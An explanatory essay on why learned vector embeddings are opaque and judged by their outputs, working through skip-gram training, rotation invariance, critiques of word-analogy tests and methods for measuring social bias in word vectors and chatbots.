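# The opacity of learned vector representations, and why people judge them by their outputs

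## What a learned vector is and why nobody can read one directly

A learned vector, also called an embedding, is a list of numbers that a trained machine learning model assigns to an input such as a word, a text, an image or a customer. Search engines compare these lists to find documents that match a query, shops compare them to recommend products, and language models (the systems behind chatbots) convert all text into them before processing it. The lists are long. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* gives 4,096 numbers per word for Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 for OpenAI's older GPT-3. Anyone who has the file can print the numbers, but they will learn almost nothing from them about what the numbers encode or how a system uses them. Researchers call this opacity, and because of it laypeople and specialists alike mostly judge learned vectors by the outputs of the systems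 that use them.

### From labelled scales to trained numbers

In early word vectors, each number had a label. Pinter (2021), in *Integrating Approaches to Word Representation*, describes how the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1952 to place concepts on scales such as weak–strong and cold–hot, and asked people for the values. "Eager" and "burning" are close on the weak–strong scale but far apart on the cold–hot one. Such a vector is readable because a person chose the scales first, but filling in the values for a whole language by hand is impractical. Pinter considers the most crucial step to be the realisation that individual dimensions need not mean anything. Researchers could then let a training procedure supply the values and choose the number of dimensions based on the data and computer memory available, but this more or less meant giving up readable coordinates.

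Training fills in a table in which each row is the vector for one word. *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) gives typical sizes of tens of thousands of rows and a few hundred to a few thousand columns. The model looks up the row it needs. The rows start out random. A method called skip-gram then goes through a large body of text and adjusts each word's vector according to the words that appear near it.

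One step of this fits on paper. It needs the dot product of two vectors, which comes from multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results. Take a vocabulary of three words in two dimensions, with random starting vectors: dog (1, −1), cat (−1, 1) and chair (2, −2). Skip-gram keeps a separate vector for each word in its role as a neighbour, and for "feed" let that be (1, 1). All three dot products with "feed" are 0, which the model converts into a probability of one half that the two words occur together. The text contains "feed the dog" and "feed the cat", so a probability of one half is too low by one half, and training adds half of the "feed" vector to each animal. Dog becomes (1.5, −0.5) and cat (−0.5, 1.5). Chair plays the part of a word drawn at random that did not occur near "feed", so training subtracts half instead and leaves it at (1.5, −2.5). (Real steps are far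 smaller, and "feed" would move too.)

The vectors for "dog" and "cat" initially pointed in opposite directions, while those for "dog" and "chair" pointed in the same direction. After the training step, the vector for "dog" has turned towards "cat" and away from "chair", although the procedure never compared these vectors with each other. "Dog" and "cat" moved closer because they appear near the same words. Training changes only the rows for words that occur in the text at hand, so any pattern in the finished table is, as Quigley notes, a product of that text and the training objective.

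### Cosine similarity, and what a rotation does to the coordinates

Suppose that after many such steps the vectors settle at dog (4, 3), cat (3, 4) and chair (4, −3). The dot product of dog and cat is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, that of dog and chair is 16 − 9 = 7, and that of cat and chair is 12 − 12 = 0. A dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so people usually divide it by the product of the two lengths. The result, called cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each of these vectors has length 5 (the square root of 16 + 9), so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 for dog and cat, 7/25 = 0.28 for dog and chair, and 0 for cat and chair. The single training step above changed the cosine similarity of dog and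 cat from −1 to −0.6, and that of dog and chair from 1 to about 0.76.

The second number is positive for both animals and negative for the furniture, but it doesn't necessarily measure how animal-like something is. To see why, we can rotate all three vectors anticlockwise by about 53 degrees, which changes (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Word | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
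| dog | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| cat | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| chair | (4, −3) | (4.8, 1.4) |

The sign of the second number no longer distinguishes animals from furniture, since it is now positive for all three words. But the dot products are the same as before. Dog and cat still give 0 × (−1.4) + 5 × 4.8 = 24, dog and chair still give 7, and cat and chair still give −6.72 + 6.72 = 0. The same is true of any two vectors, because the cross terms cancel when one multiplies out the rule, leaving the original dot product.

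The training score in skip-gram depends only on dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors. Rotating both sets together leaves the score unchanged, so training does not favour any orientation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, set this out formally for word2vec, the software that made skip-gram popular, and for GloVe, a method that works from counts of how often words occur together. In practice, each training run produces a random orientation, so researchers compare runs using quantities that rotation does not change, such as cosines (*Word Embeddings*, 2020). The argument also applies beyond words. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) contains a proof that rotating a predictive model's embeddings leaves its predictions unchanged for every input, provided the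 weights that read them rotate to match.

The relations between word vectors are also partly arbitrary, because Carrington and colleagues showed that the vectors can be stretched without changing the training score. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every neighbour vector, each dot product between a word and a neighbour stays the same. With "feed" at (1, 2), dog scores 4 + 6 = 10 before the change and 8 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 = 10 after it. But the cosine between dog and chair rises from 0.28 to 0.75, and that between cat and chair from 0 to 0.58. Both tables of vectors fit the text equally well, but they give different similarities for cat and chair. Carrington and colleagues concluded that when one set of word vectors beats another on similarity tests, much of the gap may come from which of many equally good solutions the software happened to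 reach. A suitable constraint on the word vectors during training rules out stretching and leaves only rotation, which doesn't change the cosines.

Because the orientation of the axes is arbitrary, an analyst can also look for a rotation that makes them more readable. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a method that searches for a rotation in which each word has only a few large values. The method's inventors tested the result by showing people the top words on an axis plus one intruder and asking them to spot the intruder. The rotation loses no information, but the readable axes are the analyst's choice, and the model worked just as well without them.

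### Shared dimensions, and a dispute about neurons

In large models, one concept is usually spread over many dimensions, and one dimension helps represent many concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so concepts have to share dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, still classes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

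The rotation argument fails in one place, the layers of a language model that apply a function to each number separately, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. That operation turns chair's (4, −3) into (4, 0) but leaves its rotated version, (4.8, 1.4), unchanged, so the individual axes matter in these layers. Researchers call the units on these axes neurons. For years, most of them still considered neurons unreadable because a single neuron would respond to unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

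Researchers at the company Goodfire challenged that view in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence. His colleagues followed with measurements on one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that a second model could use short written descriptions of neurons to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Within days, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share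 of their neurons to process each token (a word or fragment of a word), but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Even if each neuron has a short description, the list of descriptions may therefore be very long.

The optimists may be right, but they got their descriptions by running text through the model, watching when a neuron fired, and working out what it did to the rest of the computation, not by reading the numbers. Their findings also concern neurons, whereas an embedding that people compare only by cosine has no special axes.

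### What a tester can look at

"Vector" refers to two kinds of object, which a tester meets in different circumstances. One is the fixed-length vector that a commercial embedding service returns for each text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network behind such a service computes a vector for every token, refines these vectors through its layers, and then typically averages them into a single list of numbers, however long the document is. The customer stores that list and compares it with others.

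An activation, by contrast, is a vector that a neural network computes at an intermediate layer while processing an input. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token starts as its row in the table, and every layer adds another vector to it. The row for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, while the activations a few layers later can reflect the difference; chatbots don't show either vector to their users.

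The tests someone can run on either object depend on their access. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. A tester with white-box access can inspect and alter a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations. An embedding service outputs vectors, so its customer has every coordinate of them but still has only black-box access to the model that made them.

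A tester may examine the vector itself, its relations to other vectors, or the behaviour of the system built on it. Examining the vector itself is of little use, for the reasons above. Its relations are more informative, and a list of a word's nearest neighbours is often the first thing people ask for. But Opitz and colleagues point out that a high similarity score may reflect shared meaning, looser relatedness, paraphrase, relevance to a query or merely shared words, and the score alone does not show which. That leaves the system's behaviour, such as which documents a search engine puts first, which applicant a scoring system turns down, or what a chatbot answers.

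The literature uses "probing" for two different activities, which makes these options easy to confuse. In the everyday sense, probing a system means giving it chosen inputs and inferring something from its outputs, which is better called an output test. In the technical sense, a probe is a small model trained to predict a known property, such as part of speech, from vectors. The toy example shows why a probe can succeed where reading fails. On the original vectors, a probe for "animal" needs only the second coordinate, which is 3 for dog, 4 for cat and −3 for chair. On the rotated vectors, neither coordinate alone gives those values, but the sum −0.8 × first + 0.6 × second does. The probe learns the right combination from labelled examples, so it works however the axes are oriented. It does need the vectors, which for a language model's activations means white-box access.

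### Why output tests dominate

Barez and colleagues call measuring outputs the default way of assessing deep learning systems. Unreadable coordinates only partly explain this. They explain why nobody reads vectors directly, but not why researchers use probes and other indirect methods of studying a model's internals comparatively rarely. Those methods require access and resources that output tests do not. The companies behind many widely used models keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot analyze the internals. Even when the weights are open, the work takes computing power, specialist skill and a lot of researchers' time, and the resulting account of a mechanism is often incomplete. An output test needs a set of inputs, a run of the model and something to compare the answers with.

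Most people who ask about a learned vector care about the system's behaviour rather than the vector itself, which is a better reason than convenience for judging it by its outputs. A shopper wants sensible recommendations and an applicant wants fair treatment. Output tests check these directly, at least for the inputs that somebody thought to try. They are less suited to questions about inputs nobody tried, or about whether a system lacks some ability altogether. Output tests can confirm that an ability is present but, as Barez and colleagues observe, they cannot verify that it is absent.

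### Secrecy, lack of training and the mathematics itself

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a system can be opaque, and later writers still use her distinction. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates the reasons as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the specialist skill needed to read and write code, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason and assign meaning. A single embedding can be opaque for all three reasons at once. The provider may withhold the model, the customer may not know what a cosine is, and even an engineer who has every weight cannot say what the 1,700th coordinate stands for. The rotation example illustrates the mismatch, because no amount of disclosure or education would turn that coordinate into a labelled scale.

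The boundaries between these kinds of opacity are not sharp. Skill is a matter of degree, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has too many weights for anyone to go through. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent expert advisers where people lack training, and simpler models, which may be less accurate, where the opacity comes from the mathematics. It offers less hope of overcoming secrecy, because companies and governments have an interest in maintaining it.

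That interest is also a reason to ask which kind of opacity an organisation is claiming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against accepting claims of technical opacity without question, because the organisation chose the algorithm, the gap in performance between opaque and explainable models is often small, and useful disclosures are often feasible even when nobody can explain the model. A lender that scores customers by their embeddings may be right that no one can read the coordinates, but it can still disclose what data went into training, which decisions depend on the vectors, and how the results differ between groups of customers.

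## Word arithmetic: king, queen and the computer programmer

Before 2013, researchers usually judged a set of word vectors by picking a few words, listing the nearest neighbours of each, and checking whether the lists looked sensible. Such lists are easy to read but are a weak test, because most people would accept Italy as a neighbour of France, and nobody has to say in advance which neighbours would count as wrong. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the Google paper that introduced skip-gram, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) set a harder task. They asked questions with a single right answer, of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", and answered them by adding and subtracting vectors.

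### The rule, with small numbers

An analogy question has the form "a is to a′ as b is to what?" The program computes b − a + a′ from the words' vectors, one coordinate at a time. It then computes the cosine similarity between the result and the vector of every word in the vocabulary except a, a′ and b, and returns the word with the highest score.

Suppose man is (3, 0, 1), woman is (3, 1, 1) and king is (1, 0, 4). Going from man to woman adds (0, 1, 0), so king − man + woman is (1, 1, 4). The vocabulary has two other words.

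| Word | Vector | Cosine with (1, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0, 4) | 0.97 |
| queen | (2, 2, 4) | 0.96 |
| palace | (0, −1, 4) | 0.86 |
| woman | (3, 1, 1) | 0.57 |
| man | (3, 0, 1) | 0.52 |

King has the highest score, but it is one of the inputs, so the program skips it and returns queen. The subtraction did affect the result here, because without it the word closest to king would have been palace, at 0.94, with queen at 0.89.

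*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported the king and queen result for vectors from an older kind of network, which correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammar questions. The Google paper's test was much larger, with 8,869 semantic questions (on topics such as capitals, currencies and family relations) and 10,675 syntactic ones (on forms such as plurals and past tenses). The researchers listed word pairs by hand and combined them, so 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counted, so a synonym was marked wrong. Their best model, which used 1,000 numbers per word and was trained on six billion words of Google News, scored 65.6%, compared with 24.6% for the best of the older public vectors they tested.

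They also printed sample answers from a smaller model. Given France and Paris, it completed Italy with Rome, and given Einstein and scientist, it completed Picasso with painter. But given copper and Cu, it completed uranium with plutonium, and given Japan and sushi, it completed France with tapas.

### Why people found it convincing

Researchers had good reason to be impressed. With a vocabulary of up to a million words, a random guess is almost never right, so luck could not explain a score of 65.6%. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) calls the result especially intriguing because the vectors were not trained to solve analogies. The result also seemed to offer a way to interpret the vectors despite their opacity, since the difference between two whole vectors apparently meant "female instead of male".

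The software was also easy to use. In a column on word2vec, Church observes that researchers prefer simplicity and accessibility, and that word2vec was not the first, last or best work on vector spaces and analogies. One of its two methods trained in about a day on a single processor, whereas an earlier network had taken about eight weeks on a smaller body of text. By 2020 the analogy task had become one of the most common ways to assess word vectors, according to *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020).

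The example probably appealed to the public because it fits on one line and needs only addition and subtraction. Quanta Magazine reports that such examples enhanced the "aura" around embeddings, and quotes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick comparing the apparent change of numbers into meaning to "spinning straw into gold". The equation "king − man + woman = queen" leaves out the step in which the program discards king, so readers naturally assume that the arithmetic alone produces queen.

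### What happens without the exclusion

Mikolov and colleagues disclosed in a parenthesis that they excluded the question's own words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed how much this matters by running the test on skip-gram vectors without the exclusion. For questions such as "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?", the nearest word to the computed point was the third word in the question (here "dog") in 93% of cases and the second ("bananas") in 5%. The offset, meaning the second word's vector minus the first's, is often so short that adding it to the third word's vector barely changes it. Linzen concedes that a person would not answer "dog" either, but that is not evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

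Once the program has skipped dog, it may return dogs only because dogs is the next nearest word. Linzen ran controls to find out how often this happens. One ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of b, which got 70% of the plurals right. Another subtracted the offset instead of adding it and still got 45% right. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that singulars and plurals are neighbours, which the old lists could have shown.

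The full rule beat the controls in every category, though by very different margins. Across all 14 categories, it scored 60% on one set of vectors, compared with 31% for a control that left out only *a* and 24% for the control that used *b* alone. Reversing the questions revealed a further problem. If a constant offset leads from city to state, the same offset should lead back, but accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17% when Linzen swapped the direction. A state has many cities, so some of that drop is expected. But accuracy also fell on well-known capitals, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has only one.

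Later work, including a 2017 paper by Anna Rogers and colleagues, supported the objection. According to Fournier and Dunbar's summary in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), the standard score mixes three properties. It rises when the offsets are parallel, when the words within a pair are similar, and when groups of words, such as those for royalty and ordinary people, occupy separate regions. Only parallel offsets correspond to the parallelogram people draw to illustrate the king and queen example.

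### "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker"

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues put this analogy in the title of a paper on removing gender bias from word vectors. It and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became standard illustrations of prejudice in machine learning. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out that the program could not have returned "computer programmer" or "doctor" for the woman, because both were inputs and the code excluded input words from its answers. They changed the code to allow input words and reran the queries on Google's published vectors.

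| Query | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Excluding the input words makes sense for capitals and plurals, where the right answer always differs from the inputs, but not for occupations, where the unbiased answer is arguably the same occupation. Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to call the vectors biased for failing to return a word the code had ruled out.

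The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, though. With inputs allowed, the same program also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on the original test set falls from 71% to 21%. A rule that usually returns one of its inputs would return "doctor" whether or not the vectors carried a stereotype. The left-hand column contains some information, since it shows which word ranks highest when "doctor" is excluded, and for "she" that word is "nurse". This supports a claim about association, which is much weaker than the claim most readers took from it.

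Bolukbasi and colleagues also used their own formula, which doesn't require choosing the occupation in advance. It takes two words, such as "he" and "she", and looks for other pairs whose difference points the same way and whose words lie within a set distance of each other. But repeating a word gives a difference of zero and a score of zero, so "doctor, doctor" always comes last. Bolukbasi and colleagues also kept only the 50,000 most frequent words, which removed "gynecologist" (number 51,839) and "computer programmer" (number 57,255), so the analogy in their title came from the original rule. Nissim and colleagues varied the distance limit and vocabulary size for the doctor query, and the answer changed between "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "nurse midwife" and "woman".

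People's choices about what to ask and report had at least as much influence. A 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally entered the query backwards, and the program had completed "caucasian is to criminal as black is to" with "police". They still found an example that seemed to support their hypothesis because they looked through a list of top answers rather than taking the first. They corrected the mistake, but a later version of the paper reported that Christian is to familial as Muslim is to warzone. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce this, "warzone" ranked about 7,170th on average among the answers. Examples from the paper had meanwhile appeared in the president's opening speech at the field's main conference.

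Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other researchers have measured with statistical tests. They argue that analogies are a poor way to find these biases, and that popular articles present the examples to readers who cannot check them. They ask anyone who reports the tenth answer on a list to include the nine above it.

### The regularity that remains

The parallelograms reflect a real but weak regularity. Fournier and Dunbar cite a 2020 study they carried out with Emmanuel Dupoux, which measured the directions of the offsets separately from the similarity of the words. Offsets for the same relation were more alike than offsets between mismatched words, which is the comparison that matters, but they were still closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

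There is also a reason to expect some regularity. Skip-gram's dot product between a word vector and a neighbour vector approximates, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose "beard" makes up 0.08% of the words near king, 0.02% near queen, 0.4% near man and 0.1% near woman. In both pairs, it is four times as common near the male word. Subtracting logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio, so king − queen and man − woman both have a dot product of log 4 with the neighbour vector for "beard". If the ratios match for every neighbour word, the two differences have the same dot product with every neighbour vector. They must be the same vector, provided the neighbour vectors together span all the dimensions.

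GloVe's inventors had conjectured that analogies depend on such ratios, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for idealised vectors. The paper also restated the condition in terms of distances. The four words of an analogy form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are equally long, and under the paper's assumptions the distance between two words depends only on a score computed from how often they occur together. King and queen must therefore have the same score as man and woman, and king and man the same score as queen and woman. All four words must also lie in one plane. The proof requires vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly, which a few hundred numbers per word cannot do for a full vocabulary, and it assumes that every word occurs near itself at the same rate.

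Allen and Hospedales proposed a different condition, based on paraphrase. The analogy works when the words found around king and woman together match those found around man and queen together. They also derived explicit terms for the error when this or other conditions fail. Fournier and Dunbar tested this account on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the required word pairs occurred together within a five-word window, yet vectors trained with the same window did about as well as expected on an analogy test. Where they could calculate the paraphrase error, the pair that should have matched usually ranked in the millions among 100 million candidates. This is strong evidence that paraphrase does not explain the analogies, at least for vectors trained on a text of that size.

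Neither account explains why the ratios should match. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, suggest that words have attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. Being male would then multiply the frequency of "beard" by the same factor for kings as for commoners, and in their model this produces exact parallelograms. The model also explains an odd earlier finding that the analogy survives when researchers delete every sentence containing both king and queen, or both man and woman. Those pairings are a tiny share of the statistics, and the words' relations to the rest of the vocabulary remain. When Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries to zero in data from Wikipedia, accuracy hardly changed. They acknowledge that real language is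 messier than their model, since words like "bank" have several meanings.

Attributes in real data also interact, and *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) analyses how this affects the parallelogram. It studies a simple network that learns about shapes in two colours, and compares the direction from circle to square among red items with the same direction among blue ones. The cosine between these directions corresponds to the cosine between king − queen and man − woman. It depends on a ratio r, the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone, which is measured separately in the inputs and in the training targets. At the end of training the cosine is (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s is the square root of the product of the two values of r. If both values are 0.25, s is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The cosine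 reaches 1 only if the interaction is absent from the inputs or from the targets.

In a deeper image network that they trained, the cosine levelled off well below 1. A lower cosine makes a direction extracted from a model less reliable when someone reuses it elsewhere. In their analysis, a classifier trained to tell red squares from red circles makes more mistakes on blue ones as the cosine falls.

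## Social bias, measured first in word vectors and then in chatbots

A better test for bias than the "computer programmer" analogy would use many words, chosen in advance, and compare the result with chance. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan proposed such a test, the Word Embedding Association Test, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), which *Science* published in 2017.

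Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists have used since 1998. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are quicker when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists take the gap in reaction time as the strength of the association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarities.

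### Four word lists and a permutation test

The test needs two lists of target words, here flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, here pleasant and unpleasant. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the pleasant words − average cosine of w with the unpleasant words

The effect size then compares the two target lists:

d = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects

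Suppose the scores are 0.20 for rose, 0.10 for daisy, 0 for moth and −0.10 for wasp. The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.11, so d is about 1.8.

A permutation test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It splits the combined target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference between the groups exceeds the real one. The four words in the toy example allow only six splits. The real split gives the largest difference, but that would happen by chance one time in six, so the result proves nothing. Two lists of 25 words allow about 126 trillion splits, but the program can test a sample of them to estimate the share that exceeds the real difference.

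Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects, with a probability below one in ten million that a random split would match it. The original experiment on 32 people had given 1.35. The two effect sizes aren't comparable, because one describes variation among words and the other describes reaction times. The word-vector test gave 1.41 for typical European American and African American first names, with the European American names closer to the pleasant words. The vectors came from GloVe, which was trained on ordinary web pages without any labels on the names.

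### What the effect size depends on

Dividing by the standard deviation makes d independent of scale, so if every score in the toy example were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.8. It measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and its maximum is 2. Even a value near 2 may come from a difference in cosines too small to affect any system that uses the vectors.

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst showed that in the extreme case of one word in each target list, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. They also showed that the choice of attribute words could reverse the result. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" with the attribute words "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "man" and "woman".

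They also proved that word frequency can create a bias score where there is no bias. A word's frequency in the training text affects the length of its vector, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 3 and a dot product of 6 with the vectors for both "man" and "woman", which have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 for "man" and 6/15 = 0.4 for "woman", so the neutral word appears to lean male. Longer word lists reduce this problem but don't remove it if the words in one list are more common than those in the other.

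Those objections suggest that the test can overstate bias. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that measures of this kind can also understate it. They examined vectors that other researchers had treated to remove gender bias, in one case by subtracting each word's component along the direction from "he" to "she". After that step, "nurse" is as close to "he" as to "she", and an association test that uses those two words as attributes detects no bias. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had originally leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the treatment. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words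 predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

The objection with the widest consequences was that bias in word vectors does not reliably predict bias in the applications that use them. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish, using vectors with higher or lower association scores, to work out whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech. They found no correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the models' output that held across tasks and languages. Choosing the vectors with the lowest score could therefore produce a more biased system, and they urged researchers to measure bias in the applications.

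### Asking the chatbot to pair the words

The vector test is harder to run on chatbots. It uses one vector per word, but in a chatbot a word's activations vary with the sentence. Researchers dealt with this by placing the words in bland template sentences, an approach that the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes. But the companies behind the leading chatbots do not release the models' internal vectors. They also train the models further to avoid offensive answers, so vectors from before that training may not reflect what users see.

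Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave both reasons for dropping vectors and using a prompt. It begins "Here is a list of words. For each word, pick a word", offers two options such as Julia and Ben, and then lists words in random order, half of them from each of two groups such as weddings and offices. They call this the LLM Word Association Test. Its score is

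(share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In one of the published responses, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" to English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry, and "boy" to physics, astronomy, engineering, maths, geology, philosophy and history. Five of the seven "girl" subjects are humanities and five of the seven "boy" subjects are sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

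The published formula doesn't match one of the paper's own examples. In that example, Julia receives 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben 6 of 7 office words, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The formula instead divides by the total number of words each name receives, four for Julia and ten for Ben, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two versions agree when each name receives half the words, as in the school example, and differ when a model favours one name.

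Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four smaller open models based on Llama. They covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, mostly from existing psychological tests. The average score in the main run was 0.24, with models ranging from 0.03 for the smallest Llama chat model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Yet GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on conventional tests. On questions with too little information to single out either group, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

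| Options offered | Words to label | GPT-4 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black" or "white" | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| African American or European American surnames | pleasant and unpleasant | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| disabled or not | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| women's or men's names | family and career | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| female or male terms | humanities and science | 0.68 | 0.30 |
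| gay or straight | pleasant and unpleasant | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The results are much less stable than the averages suggest. The main text of Bai and colleagues' paper reports consistent bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but its supplement lists 15 for the main run and 17 for a reworded prompt. GPT-4 scored 0.89 on Hispanic names in a pilot during the winter of 2023–24 and 0.00 in the replication that spring. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on the preprint, argues that an effect size of this kind depends on whether one samples prompts, training runs or models, and that a large one is not hard to produce without an agreed standard. This objection undermines the results for ethnic names but has less force against those for gender and career, where GPT-4 scored between 0.76 and 0.92 on all three wordings of the prompt.

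### How well the scores predicted decisions

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In another, it matched two job candidates to an executive post and a secretarial one. Most models' decisions leaned towards the stereotype, though less strongly than their word pairings. The bias also shrank when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. For example, it usually agreed that a woman should take a science class.

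To find out which score predicted the decisions better, the researchers had GPT-4 pair the words and make the decision within one prompt, 617 times, and ran the vector test on the same words. The word-pairing score had a correlation of 0.35 with the decisions, compared with 0.19 for the vector score. In the fitted model, the probability of a discriminatory decision is about 61% when GPT-4 pairs the words evenly (a score of 0) and about 81% at a score of 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.68.

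This comparison favoured the prompt in two ways. First, GPT-4 had its own word pairs in front of it when it made the decision, and both people and models tend to continue a pattern. Second, OpenAI does not release GPT-4's vectors, so the vector score came from a different OpenAI model, built for search. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ and that their decisions closely resemble the word test.

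They repeated the comparison on an open model, Llama 3 8B, where both scores came from the same system. The pairing score again predicted decisions and the score from the last layer's vectors did not, although the test had only 133 usable responses. When they averaged the scores by stereotype, the vector scores from layer 13 of 32 had a correlation of 0.73 with the pairing scores, while those from the last layer had no significant correlation. A poor result from a model's vectors may therefore be due to the choice of layer.

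The hiring task also revealed a bias that the word test had missed. GPT-4's pairing scores for Hispanic names were near zero in the main run of the word test, but in the hiring task GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Hispanic names for the lower-status job. These results don't contradict each other, because the word test used pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, while the hiring task used jobs.

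### An association, or a reading of the task

A list of seven wedding words and seven office words, with Julia and Ben as the only options, looks like a sorting puzzle. Someone who knows the stereotype and rejects it might still sort the words by it, because they can guess what the puzzle's author had in mind and the prompt offers no other basis for choosing. A model trained to be helpful will rarely reply that the names have nothing to do with the words. The human test avoids some of this problem by measuring speed, whereas the chatbot only gives an answer. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores for that reason.

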